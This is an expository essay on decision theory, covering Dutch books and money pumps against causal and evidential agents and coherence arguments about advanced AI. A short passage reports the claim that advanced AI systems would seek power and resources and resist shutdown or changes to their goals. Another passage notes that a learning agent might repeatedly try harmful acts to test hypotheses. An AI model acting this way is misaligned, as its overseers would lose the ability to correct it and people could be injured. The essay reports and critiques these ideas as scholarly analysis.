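The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor, who let us say is right 99% of the time, has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that one. Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent values each act by its credences conditional on doing it. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1 million = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1 million + $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent uses its unconditional credences about everything its act cannot affect. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so however likely the agent thinks it is that the million is there, taking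 both is worth $1,000 more. In symbols,

evidential value of a = Σ P(s given a) × U(a, s),

causal value of a = Σ P(s) × U(a, s),

where s ranges over the states of the world that the act a cannot affect and U(a, s) is the payoff.

An evidential agent and a causal agent can have identical, coherent credences and still choose differently, so a bookmaker who looks only for incoherent prices cannot tell them apart. Evidential agents usually leave Newcomb's problem richer than causal agents. Defenders of causal theory reply that the causal agent faced an empty box and took all the money available. It expects the box to be empty and would never pay more than $1,000 to play, so it does not lose money voluntarily.

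### A seller who predicts her customer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, constructed a case in which a causal agent voluntarily loses money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both know this.

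If the buyer takes a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3. The box is worth 75 cents on average and he pays a dollar for it, so he loses an average of 25 cents. An evidential buyer does this calculation and declines to buy.

A causal buyer reasons that the money is already in place. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would take the first box or the second, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would take neither. The first box is full unless she predicted he would take it, so his credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁. These two credences add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. By his calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50 and buying it gains him at least 50 cents, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he knows which box he took and, like the seller, is 75% sure that it is empty. The seller can expect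 to make $2,500 on ten thousand such sales.

The seller could profit even if she were right only 51% of the time, by putting $2.02 in a box instead of $3. The buyer would then value one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, though it is worth about 99 cents. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against humans and won 61% more often than it lost. Anyone with the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

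The sale alone is not a Dutch book, because the buyer sometimes finds $3, but an extra step makes his loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. He knows he will buy one, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both the cancellation and the boxes and lost nothing.

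The seller seems to break the usual condition that a bookmaker must know no more than the agent, since she knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes without the seller looking inside. They also trace the loss to the buyer's reasoning on Tuesday. An evidential agent that expected to become a causal one overnight would also pay the 20 cents.

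### Coins, plans and worst cases

The buyer might toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller cannot predict the toss, the buyer will pick a full box at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average. But causal theory never requires him to toss it, because he expects no more from the toss than from the better of the two boxes. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically obeys the theory and keeps losing. The seller could also empty both boxes whenever she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a causal buyer would choose without it. Outside thought experiments, randomizing is still a good defense for software. In later work, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer grant that to predict a program that randomizes, an adversary would need its code, its exact machine state and all its random inputs.

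Some causal theorists require an act to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who is sure of doing it. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. If he is sure he will take one box, the other looks full, and if he is sure he will refuse both, both look full.

He could instead choose a plan on Monday and carry it out on Tuesday. Refusing both offers is better than paying 20 cents, so he would avoid the certain loss. But if the seller made only Tuesday's offer, he would have no earlier plan to follow and would still lose 25 cents on average. This approach also lets a trivial decision change a later, unrelated choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. The predictor examines the agent on Friday, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent always follows the plan it would have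 liked to commit to before its first decision. It will take one box on Saturday, because on Thursday it could still have influenced the prediction. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the prediction, so it would take both boxes.

A more promising repair is the worst-case rule that some agents with imprecise credences use. The buyer considers one probability distribution under which the first box is probably empty and another under which the second is. Buying either box has a negative expected value under one of these distributions, so he refuses both. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because under every distribution taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Elga thought it irrational to refuse both of two bets that together guarantee a gain. A buyer with a single distribution is exploitable for a related reason, since any such distribution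 makes at least one box seem worth more than its price.

### Betting on one's own choice

In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski (2019) argued more generally that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whenever its causal expectation of an act's payoff differs from its conditional expectation. "CDT" stands for causal decision theory.

The first version of the argument uses a case called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted which city a man will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. The man can stay in Damascus or run, and he is equally likely to do either. Under causal theory, while he is deciding, he gives himself a 50% chance of surviving whichever he picks. A bookmaker lets him combine his choice with a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. He values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it. Once he has acted, he updates on what he did and sees no chance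 of surviving. The bookmaker now offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives, and he accepts. The payments of 3 cancel, so he has lost 0.5 whether he lives or dies. He could foresee the second trade, but the bookmaker will offer it whether or not he accepts the first, so foreseeing it gives him no reason to refuse the first.

Appel objected that this method does not work for every disagreement between the two expectations. A robot might slightly prefer the left path to the right one, and go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would be a disaster. Its conditional expectation for going right would then be very low, though its causal expectation would be only slightly lower than for going left. To exploit the difference with a side bet, the bookmaker would have to make the right path attractive. This would give the robot a good reason to go right, so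 doing so would no longer be a sign of damage. Demski answered by reversing the order, so that the bookmaker sells the robot a bet before it decides and buys the bet back while it is deciding.

A revised argument, which Demski published in October 2020, works in this way. Let C be the agent's causal expectation for act a, let E be its conditional expectation, and suppose that C is greater. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker sells it a certificate. If the agent does a, the certificate pays C minus the actual payoff, and the holder owes the difference if this is negative. If the agent does anything else, the certificate pays nothing. In advance, the agent values it at

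P(a) × (C − E),

and the bookmaker charges a little less. While the agent is deciding, he offers to buy the certificate back for half the price. When the agent considers doing a, it uses its causal expectation, so the certificate is worth C − C = 0. When it considers any other act, the certificate is also worth nothing. Whatever it is about to do, it sells. If E is greater than C, the bookmaker reverses the sign of the payment.

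Suppose the box buyer is sure to buy a box and equally likely to pick either. His causal expectation for the first box is a gain of 50 cents, and his conditional expectation is a loss of 25 cents. In advance, the certificate is worth 0.5 × 75 = 37.5 cents to him. A bookmaker sells it to him for 30 cents and buys it back for 15 while he is choosing, so he has lost 15 cents before he buys a box. The bookmaker does not need to know which box he will take, and the buyer learns nothing between the two trades.

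The argument assumes that the certificate does not change how likely the agent is to do each act. Keeping the stakes small makes this plausible in most cases. Demski concludes only that agents' causal expectations should agree with their conditional ones, not that agents should give up causal reasoning. A causal agent could comply by using a broader idea of causation that includes the link between its choice and an accurate prediction of that choice.

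### Acts the agent is sure not to do

The bookmaker's profit is at most P(a) × (C − E), so it approaches zero as the agent becomes certain that it will not do a. When P(a) is zero, the conditional expectation is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

This exception covers Newcomb's problem. A causal agent that is certain to take both boxes agrees with an evidential agent about what taking both is worth, and they disagree only about the value of taking one box, which the causal agent is sure it won't do. If the causal agent thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it would take one box, a bookmaker could sell it a certificate for up to about a dollar, even though the causal and evidential expectations for taking one box differ by nearly a million dollars.

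Demski replies that realistic agents are rarely certain of their own choices. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try every act occasionally, and a logical inductor gives credence zero only to what the axioms refute. But the source of the uncertainty matters. In some learning systems, a random-number generator occasionally overrides the agent's choice, and the certificate is then valuable only because of the overrides. When the agent makes its own choice, it sells a certificate that has become worthless, and when the generator overrides it, it keeps the certificate and profits on average. The agent is right to accept this ordinary gamble. Demski grants that such an agent escapes the book, but still faults causal theory for recommending the sale.

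The exception does not help the buyer of the boxes, because if he became certain of taking the first box, the second would look better to him.

### What an agent controls

In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz defends causal decision theory against a Dutch book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent may press a button. Pressing it costs $1 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would press it, and gains $1 if she predicted that it would not. Afterward, the agent can bet that she was right, winning 50 cents if she was and losing $1.50 if she was not. An agent that trusts the predictor will take the bet. If it pressed the button, it then loses 50 cents in total whether or not she was right. Ahmed argues that a causal agent that is confident she predicted pressing will press, because otherwise it would lose $1.50 on the bet.

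Schwarz replies that this confidence should not stay fixed during deliberation. As the agent leans toward not pressing the button, it becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this. Not pressing is then a stable decision too, and it is worth 50 cents. There is also a stable state of complete indecision, worth nothing on average. Schwarz's version of causal theory selects the best stable state, so the agent does not press the button. The defense succeeds here because the agent has a good option that is ratifiable, whereas none of the box buyer's three options is.

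In a companion post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz considers the wider complaint that causal agents make sequences of choices when another sequence would certainly have been better. The reply is that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. When both defect, neither could have brought about the better outcome alone. Similarly, the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday does as well as he can, given what he will do on Tuesday.

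This reply resembles Christensen's about the couple who disagree over the chance of rain. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that an agent may reasonably change its view of a choice if something happens in between. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, but afterward it would take both, because it can no longer influence the prediction. But nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The reply also doesn't explain the average loss of 25 cents on Tuesday's offer. And it is weaker for artificial agents than for people, because a designer writes the code for both days at once and can see that a program refusing both offers loses nothing.

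### When the evidential agent earns less

A causal theorist can also respond with a case in which the evidential agent does worse. In a game from Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, a player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon hears the word but does not see the coin, and tries to guess how it landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would say after heads and after tails. If the word gives it no information, or surprises it, it guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

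| Coin and word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every player says "up". After tails, an evidential player assumes that the demon predicted whatever she is about to say. If she says "up", the demon learns nothing from it, so it guesses at random and she gets 34 on average. If she says "down", the demon knows the coin landed tails and she gets 44, so she says "down". Her word always reveals how the coin landed, so she averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42.

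Gallow proposes a version of causal theory that, in this game, means adding what each word would earn under each possible prediction. If the demon predicted "down" after tails, saying "up" would trick it into guessing heads, for a payoff of 40. If it predicted "up", saying "down" would surprise it, for an average payoff of 22. The totals are 34 + 40 = 74 for "up" and 22 + 44 = 66 for "down", so Gallow's player always says "up". The demon always has to guess, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

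Weatherson uses this case to criticize the practice of judging decision theories by which agents end up richer, not to refute evidential theory. If the payoff of 400 were 50, Gallow's player would average 39.5 and the evidential player would come out ahead, although neither would say anything different. The case undermines the argument from average earnings in Newcomb's problem. It is a weaker answer to Oesterheld and Conitzer, because the evidential player gets at least 40 (barring a rare mistake by the demon), while the buyer of the boxes takes a loss that he could have avoided by walking away.

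### Agents that forget or have copies

An agent can also be offered the same bet more than once without knowing it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. *Halfers* think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and *thirders* think it should be 1/3.

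Say a bookmaker offers to trade a ticket that pays $1 on heads every time she wakes. A causal Beauty considers only the ticket in front of her, so her price equals her credence. An evidential Beauty treats her decision as evidence that she makes the same trade at any other waking. If her credence in heads is p, a price of q is fair to her when

p(1 − q) = (1 − p) × 2q,

because she will lose the price twice if the coin landed tails. Her price is therefore p/(2 − p). On Sunday, both types of agent still value a ticket on heads or tails at 50 cents.

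| Decision theory | Waking credence in heads | Waking price | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1/2 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Causal | 1/3 | $0.33 | None |
| Evidential | 1/2 | $0.33 | None |
| Evidential | 1/3 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

The bookmaker exploits the causal halfer by selling her 1.5 tails tickets on Sunday for 75 cents and a heads ticket for 50 cents each time she wakes. She spends $1.25 and collects $1 if the coin lands heads, and spends $1.75 and collects $1.50 if it lands tails. He exploits the evidential thirder by selling her 1.2 heads tickets on Sunday for 60 cents and buying a heads ticket from her for 20 cents each time she wakes. If the waking price is 33 cents, the waking trades are fair by Sunday's odds, so he cannot guarantee a profit from them.

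*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) credits Hitchcock (2004) with the Dutch book against causal halfers and Briggs (2010) with the one against evidential thirders. Together, these arguments imply that which credence protects Beauty from a Dutch book depends on her decision theory. They also imply that a bookmaker cannot infer her credence from her betting prices alone, since a causal thirder and an evidential halfer would both have a waking price of 33 cents.

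*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* adds a Dutch book against causal thirders in a generalized version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which would leave a causal Beauty with no credence that is safe in every version. Conitzer had earlier described a variant in which evidential agents are inconsistent over time.

A program is in Beauty's position if its operator resets it to an earlier state or runs a second copy. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a game for two clones. After buying a favorable side bet, each clone can open a box, and opening it is $10 better on average whatever the other clone does. Clones that follow causal decision theory therefore both open their boxes, and each loses $5 whichever way a coin lands. If neither had opened a box, each would have gained $5 on average. Schwarz still thinks the causal choice is right, since neither clone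 can affect what the other does. An owner who ran both clones would lose $10 every time, which is a good reason to program them differently.

### Learning which advice to follow

Either decision theory requires an agent to have expectations about acts it will not perform, and the agent never finds out whether those expectations were right. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives. They start from a simplified version of the box sale, in which the agent can take 50 cents or a box. The box contains $1 if the agent's own program, run on this decision, takes the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. Whichever option the agent knew it would take, the other would be better, so no agent could know what both options are worth and always take the better one.

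Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite list of options and a reward between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* is a rule that, for each decision, recommends an option and states a reward, called its promise. The agent has to consider every hypothesis in some class, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

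- *No overestimation*: if eₜ is its estimate and rₜ its reward in round t, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds has no positive limit, so any lasting excess shrinks to zero.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have reason to reject it. The agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the sum of reward minus promise over those tests must fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

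An agent could meet the first condition by always estimating zero. To meet the second condition as well, it would have to test every hypothesis that repeatedly predicted higher earnings than it had estimated, and raise its estimates to match the hypotheses whose predictions were met. The first condition would then require it to earn what it had estimated.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and it bids the smaller of the reward it promises and its balance. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i after round n. The allowances shrink over time, but each hypothesis's total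 allowance grows without limit, so one that has lost everything will eventually get another chance.

In the simplified box sale, let hypothesis 1 recommend the 50 cents and promise 50 cents, and let hypothesis 2 recommend the box and promise $1. Hypothesis 1 breaks even whenever it wins, so after the first round it can always bid 50 cents. To outbid it, hypothesis 2 needs a balance of more than 50 cents, which it first has in round 5. The agent then takes the box, which is empty because the agent took it, and hypothesis 2 loses its bid. Hypothesis 2 wins again in rounds 34 and 249, and each wait is about seven times as long as the last. The share of rounds in which the agent takes the 50 cents therefore approaches 100%.

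The general theorem is that if one option always guarantees a reward of at least L, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate L, the agent will average at least L in the long run. Such a buyer could still occasionally buy the seller's boxes, but his average loss would shrink to zero. These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to value a bet on an unpredictable binary digit of pi at one half.

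Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer show that the usual measure of regret, which compares an agent's payoff with that of the best act in hindsight, can favor the wrong behavior when payoffs depend on the agent's own policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have earned it 1. An agent that always takes the second option has no regret but earns only 0.25.

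### Cooperation and its limits

When two of these agents play a game against each other, many outcomes are possible. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove a *folk theorem*, the usual name in game theory for results of this type. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed act, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, each agent will average at least the amount it could guarantee itself with a single fixed act.

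In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player can guarantee 0.3 by defecting, so the theorem allows two agents to cooperate almost all the time. Neither agent threatens to punish the other later, because each considers only the current round.

The proof depends on how the agents test rival hypotheses. Both cooperate in nearly every round and estimate a reward of 0.5. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 0.9, the agent has to keep testing it because the prediction exceeds its own estimate. The two agents coordinate their random choices so that whenever one tests such a hypothesis, the other defects. Each test then earns 0.3 instead of the predicted 0.9, so the hypothesis's record keeps getting worse. The theorem therefore shows that the criterion permits cooperation,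 not that agents built separately would learn to cooperate. The criterion also permits a pair to settle on a pattern in which each agent earns only 0.31.

Like logical induction, the criterion allows any behavior for a finite time. It also doesn't account for how a choice affects later rewards, so an agent can meet it without accepting a small loss now for a large gain later. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If it could run within their time limit, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that hypothesis, so it would never see the failed tests required to reject it. The auction's computing time exceeds the hypotheses' limit only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

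For a designer, the most serious drawback is probably that the agent must keep testing hypotheses. In the theory, no single test can affect the long-run average, because every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the series never ends. In practice, a hypothesis might predict a large reward for an act that would destroy the system or injure someone, and the agent could satisfy the criterion only by trying the act repeatedly or by raising its estimate to match the prediction.

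## Does avoiding exploitation make an agent maximize expected utility?

The arguments so far concern what an agent should believe or expect. AI safety researchers have also used the threat of a sure loss to predict an advanced AI's choices. They expect it to act as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility.

Omohundro argued for this in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed the idea in later essays. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

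1. Unless an agent's choices fit some utility function in this way, there are situations in which it will pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect it cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit a utility function.

People who use the argument usually add that such systems are likely to seek power and resources, and to resist shutdown or changes to their goals.

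### Coherent beliefs, circular preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms. A lottery is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
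- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when both come with the same alternative Z.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z if the chance of X is high enough, but not if the chance is too low.

The theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain only credences. An agent could have coherent credences and still prefer apples to bananas, bananas to carrots, and carrots to apples. Showing that something is wrong with these preferences requires a *money pump*, a series of trades that the preferences permit and that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have had. Rabinowicz treats Dutch books and money pumps as arguments of the same kind with different targets.

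Gustafsson (2022) describes the standard money pump. The agent starts with an apple, trades it for a carrot, and trades the carrot for a banana. Then it pays a cent to trade the banana for an apple. It now has what it started with, minus a cent. Repeating the cycle ten thousand times would cost it $100.

An agent that looks ahead can escape this pump. If it knows that only these three trades are on offer, it can see that accepting the banana would leave it with an apple and one cent less. It prefers the carrot to that, so it keeps the carrot. But as Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*, other pumps work against agents with foresight. Suppose a seller first offers the agent an apple for a cent. If it declines, she will offer a free banana, and if it declines that too, she will let it choose between a free carrot and a free apple. The agent knows it would pick the carrot at the end,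 so it would accept the banana instead. But it prefers an apple to a banana even at the cost of a cent, so it buys the apple at the start. Its own preferences require it to pay for an apple it could have had for free.

### The egg and the album

Completeness is harder to defend. Thornley imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make it prefer that pot. But the agent may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar added. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the same test to decide whether a consumer is indifferent between two baskets of fruit or cannot rank them.

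Gustafsson discusses a money pump for such agents that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and A−. It has no preference between A and B, so it may move on. It has no preference between B and A− either, so it may then take A−. If it does both, it ends up with A− even though it could have had A. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each step would do this a quarter of the time.

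In this pump, the agent can lose but doesn't have to. It could have taken A at the start or B at the end without going against its preferences, whereas the fruit buyer could not have avoided a loss without going against its own.

Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has turned down A will then take B. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. The argument assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will face, and can work out what it would do later.

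The policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences. Suppose it did, and the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. So everything the agent could get by turning down A was worse than A, and an agent with foresight would have taken A.

A commenter found a case where the policy goes wrong. Suppose an agent chooses a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of paying $100 over $50, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers $40 for the worthless ticket. The agent should accept, but the policy forbids it because $40 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley amended the policy to apply only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. Sami Petersen has since argued more formally that agents with incomplete preferences need not be vulnerable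 to money pumps.

A simpler policy, from John Wentworth's essay "Why Subagents?", is to trade only for something strictly better than what one has. An agent that starts with A and follows this rule never ends up with A−, a worse version of A. But if someone offers to swap A for B, which the agent doesn't prefer to A, and then B for A plus a dollar, the agent refuses the first swap and misses the dollar.

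### Does the past matter?

Gustafsson has another money pump that is meant to force the loss. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. An agent that has passed up A may therefore take A−, since A is no longer available. But ending up with A− is irrational, so one of the agent's choices must have been irrational, and the only candidate is passing up A. Gustafsson concludes that the agent must take A rather than move on to a choice between B and A−. He then builds a series of choices in which this rule and the agent's incomplete preferences together force it to lose.

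Elga appeals to a similar idea when he argues that Sally's earlier refusal of a bet should not affect her next decision. In his book, Gustafsson also argues against resolute choice, the view that an agent can avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan. Thornley replies that this dispute about rationality doesn't settle the prediction about advanced AI systems. To establish the prediction, one would have to show that these systems will ignore the options they have turned down, and a system that remembers those options has a good reason to consider them.

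Commenters on Thornley's post raised several other objections. One proposed completing the agent's preferences for it, by swapping any two goods it could not rank in whichever direction kept the money pump going. This works only if the agent always agrees to such swaps, and an agent that follows Thornley's policy does not. Another argued that an agent with a long enough history of choices will appear to have complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this could happen, but said it would take a sufficiently wide variety of choices and might never happen.

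Thornley also made a partial concession about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, pay a cent to trade C for B, and then pay another cent to trade B for A. If it knew about the trades beforehand, it would take A at the start. But Thornley came to doubt that it is reasonable to assume such knowledge when predicting what AI systems will do. Without that assumption, this money pump gives some reason to expect transitive preferences. Thornley's defense of incomplete preferences uses the same assumption, though he adds that an agent surprised by a trade can blame its ignorance instead of its preferences.

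A more constructive suggestion was that an agent with incomplete preferences might behave as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and followed it to the end. One function could rank the egg above the album and another the album above the egg, but both would rank A above A−, so the agent would never finish with A−. Thornley thought this conjecture sounded right and was close to a known theorem. If it is right, such an agent could look like an expected-utility maximizer in any single game, even if no single utility function fit its choices across many games.

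### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky and others have also cited the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. A policy here is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability.

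Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6 in any weather, and carrying nothing has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 on a dry day. A leaky raincoat has a utility of 2 in rain and 7 on a dry day. Neither alternative beats the raincoat in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, with an average utility of 3 in rain and 8 on a dry day. The raincoat is also not the best choice at any probability of rain. The umbrella is best above 40%, and carrying nothing is best below 40%.

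The proof uses geometry much like de Finetti's. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the possible circumstances. If no other policy dominates a policy, a line separates its point from all the points that would dominate it, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities.

However, the theorem takes the agent's utilities as given. As Thornley points out, it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. An agent with a preferential gap between dry clothes and free hands has no single set of coordinates to put on the graph, so the theorem cannot show that the agent must close the gap.

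Yudkowsky answered that it matters whether an agent is dominated, not whether a utility function can represent it. A rock trivially avoids being dominated, and he asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, does not look like an expected-utility maximizer, and still avoids domination. Another participant suggested an agent that cannot rank an apple against a banana but will swap an apple for a banana and $10,000. Nobody in the discussion identified any free money that this agent passes up. But it is a toy example, and nobody described in any detail a capable system with such preferences.

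### From exploitation to prediction

The philosopher Adam Bales agrees that the argument fails as a prediction, though for partly different reasons. He thinks money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, whether the chance is 10% or one in a billion. This violates continuity and may seem extravagant, but the cent removes a risk, so the agent has not suffered a guaranteed loss.

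Like Casper, Bales doubts that AI developers or market pressure will remove every vulnerability, since one that nobody exploits does no harm. He adds that a system with flawless preferences can still lose money to a fraudster or a better-informed investor. An agent may also need an impossible amount of computation to choose exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though majority voting can give them circular preferences. For example, if Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

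Self-improvement may not remove circular preferences either. If the fruit buyer designed a successor that preferred apples to carrots, the successor would pay to swap a carrot for an apple. The fruit buyer prefers carrots to apples, so it would regard this as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales's last objection is that the conclusion would be uninformative even if true, because any behavior fits some utility function. The fruit buyer who keeps paying to trade in a circle may want a carrot at noon, a banana at one o'clock and an apple at two. Thornley makes a related point about an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but not if it enjoys the sequence of trades. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know something about what it values, and we can't learn that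 from the threat of exploitation.

Bales thinks weaker arguments may still work. Pressure to be competent could push AI systems toward expected-utility maximization in the situations they meet most often, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. Researchers could also drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. With independent evidence about the systems' goals, the resulting model might yield useful predictions. Grace (2021) had already defended a claim of this kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Stronger forces could outweigh this one, so how closely actual systems fit the axioms remains an open question.

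### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

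P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved with the size of the language model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, while random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

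These results are good evidence against widespread cycles, but weak evidence about preferential gaps. The models had to pick A or B, and Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively the models chose. The fitted formula can also match the choices of an indifferent agent and an agent with a gap perfectly, so a good fit doesn't rule out a gap. Suppose two outcomes start with equal average utilities and an extra dollar adds 0.1 to one of them. If the square root in the formula is 0.05, the model will choose the improved outcome 98% of the time, as an indifferent agent should. If it is 2, the model will do so only 52% of the time, as an agent with a gap might.

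The same experiments found a possible money pump over time. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.1n. Today it values $1,000 in 12 months at about $455 and $1,100 in 14 months at about $458, so it will pay a dollar to swap the earlier payment for the later one. In a year, when the $1,000 is due, it will value the later payment at only $917 and pay another dollar to swap back. It will then have its original payment and $2 less, unless it foresees the second swap and refuses the first. Mazeika and colleagues only offered choices between immediate and delayed payments, so they did not test whether a model would reverse its choice in this way.

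Studies that analyze each order of the options separately find less consistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices each, one for every combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 cases, a model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. Only 8 cases passed a stricter test, in which the model had to choose the higher-ranked principle at least 90% of the time, and 6 of those were from GPT-5.2. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models generally made transitive choices, and that the only violations came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

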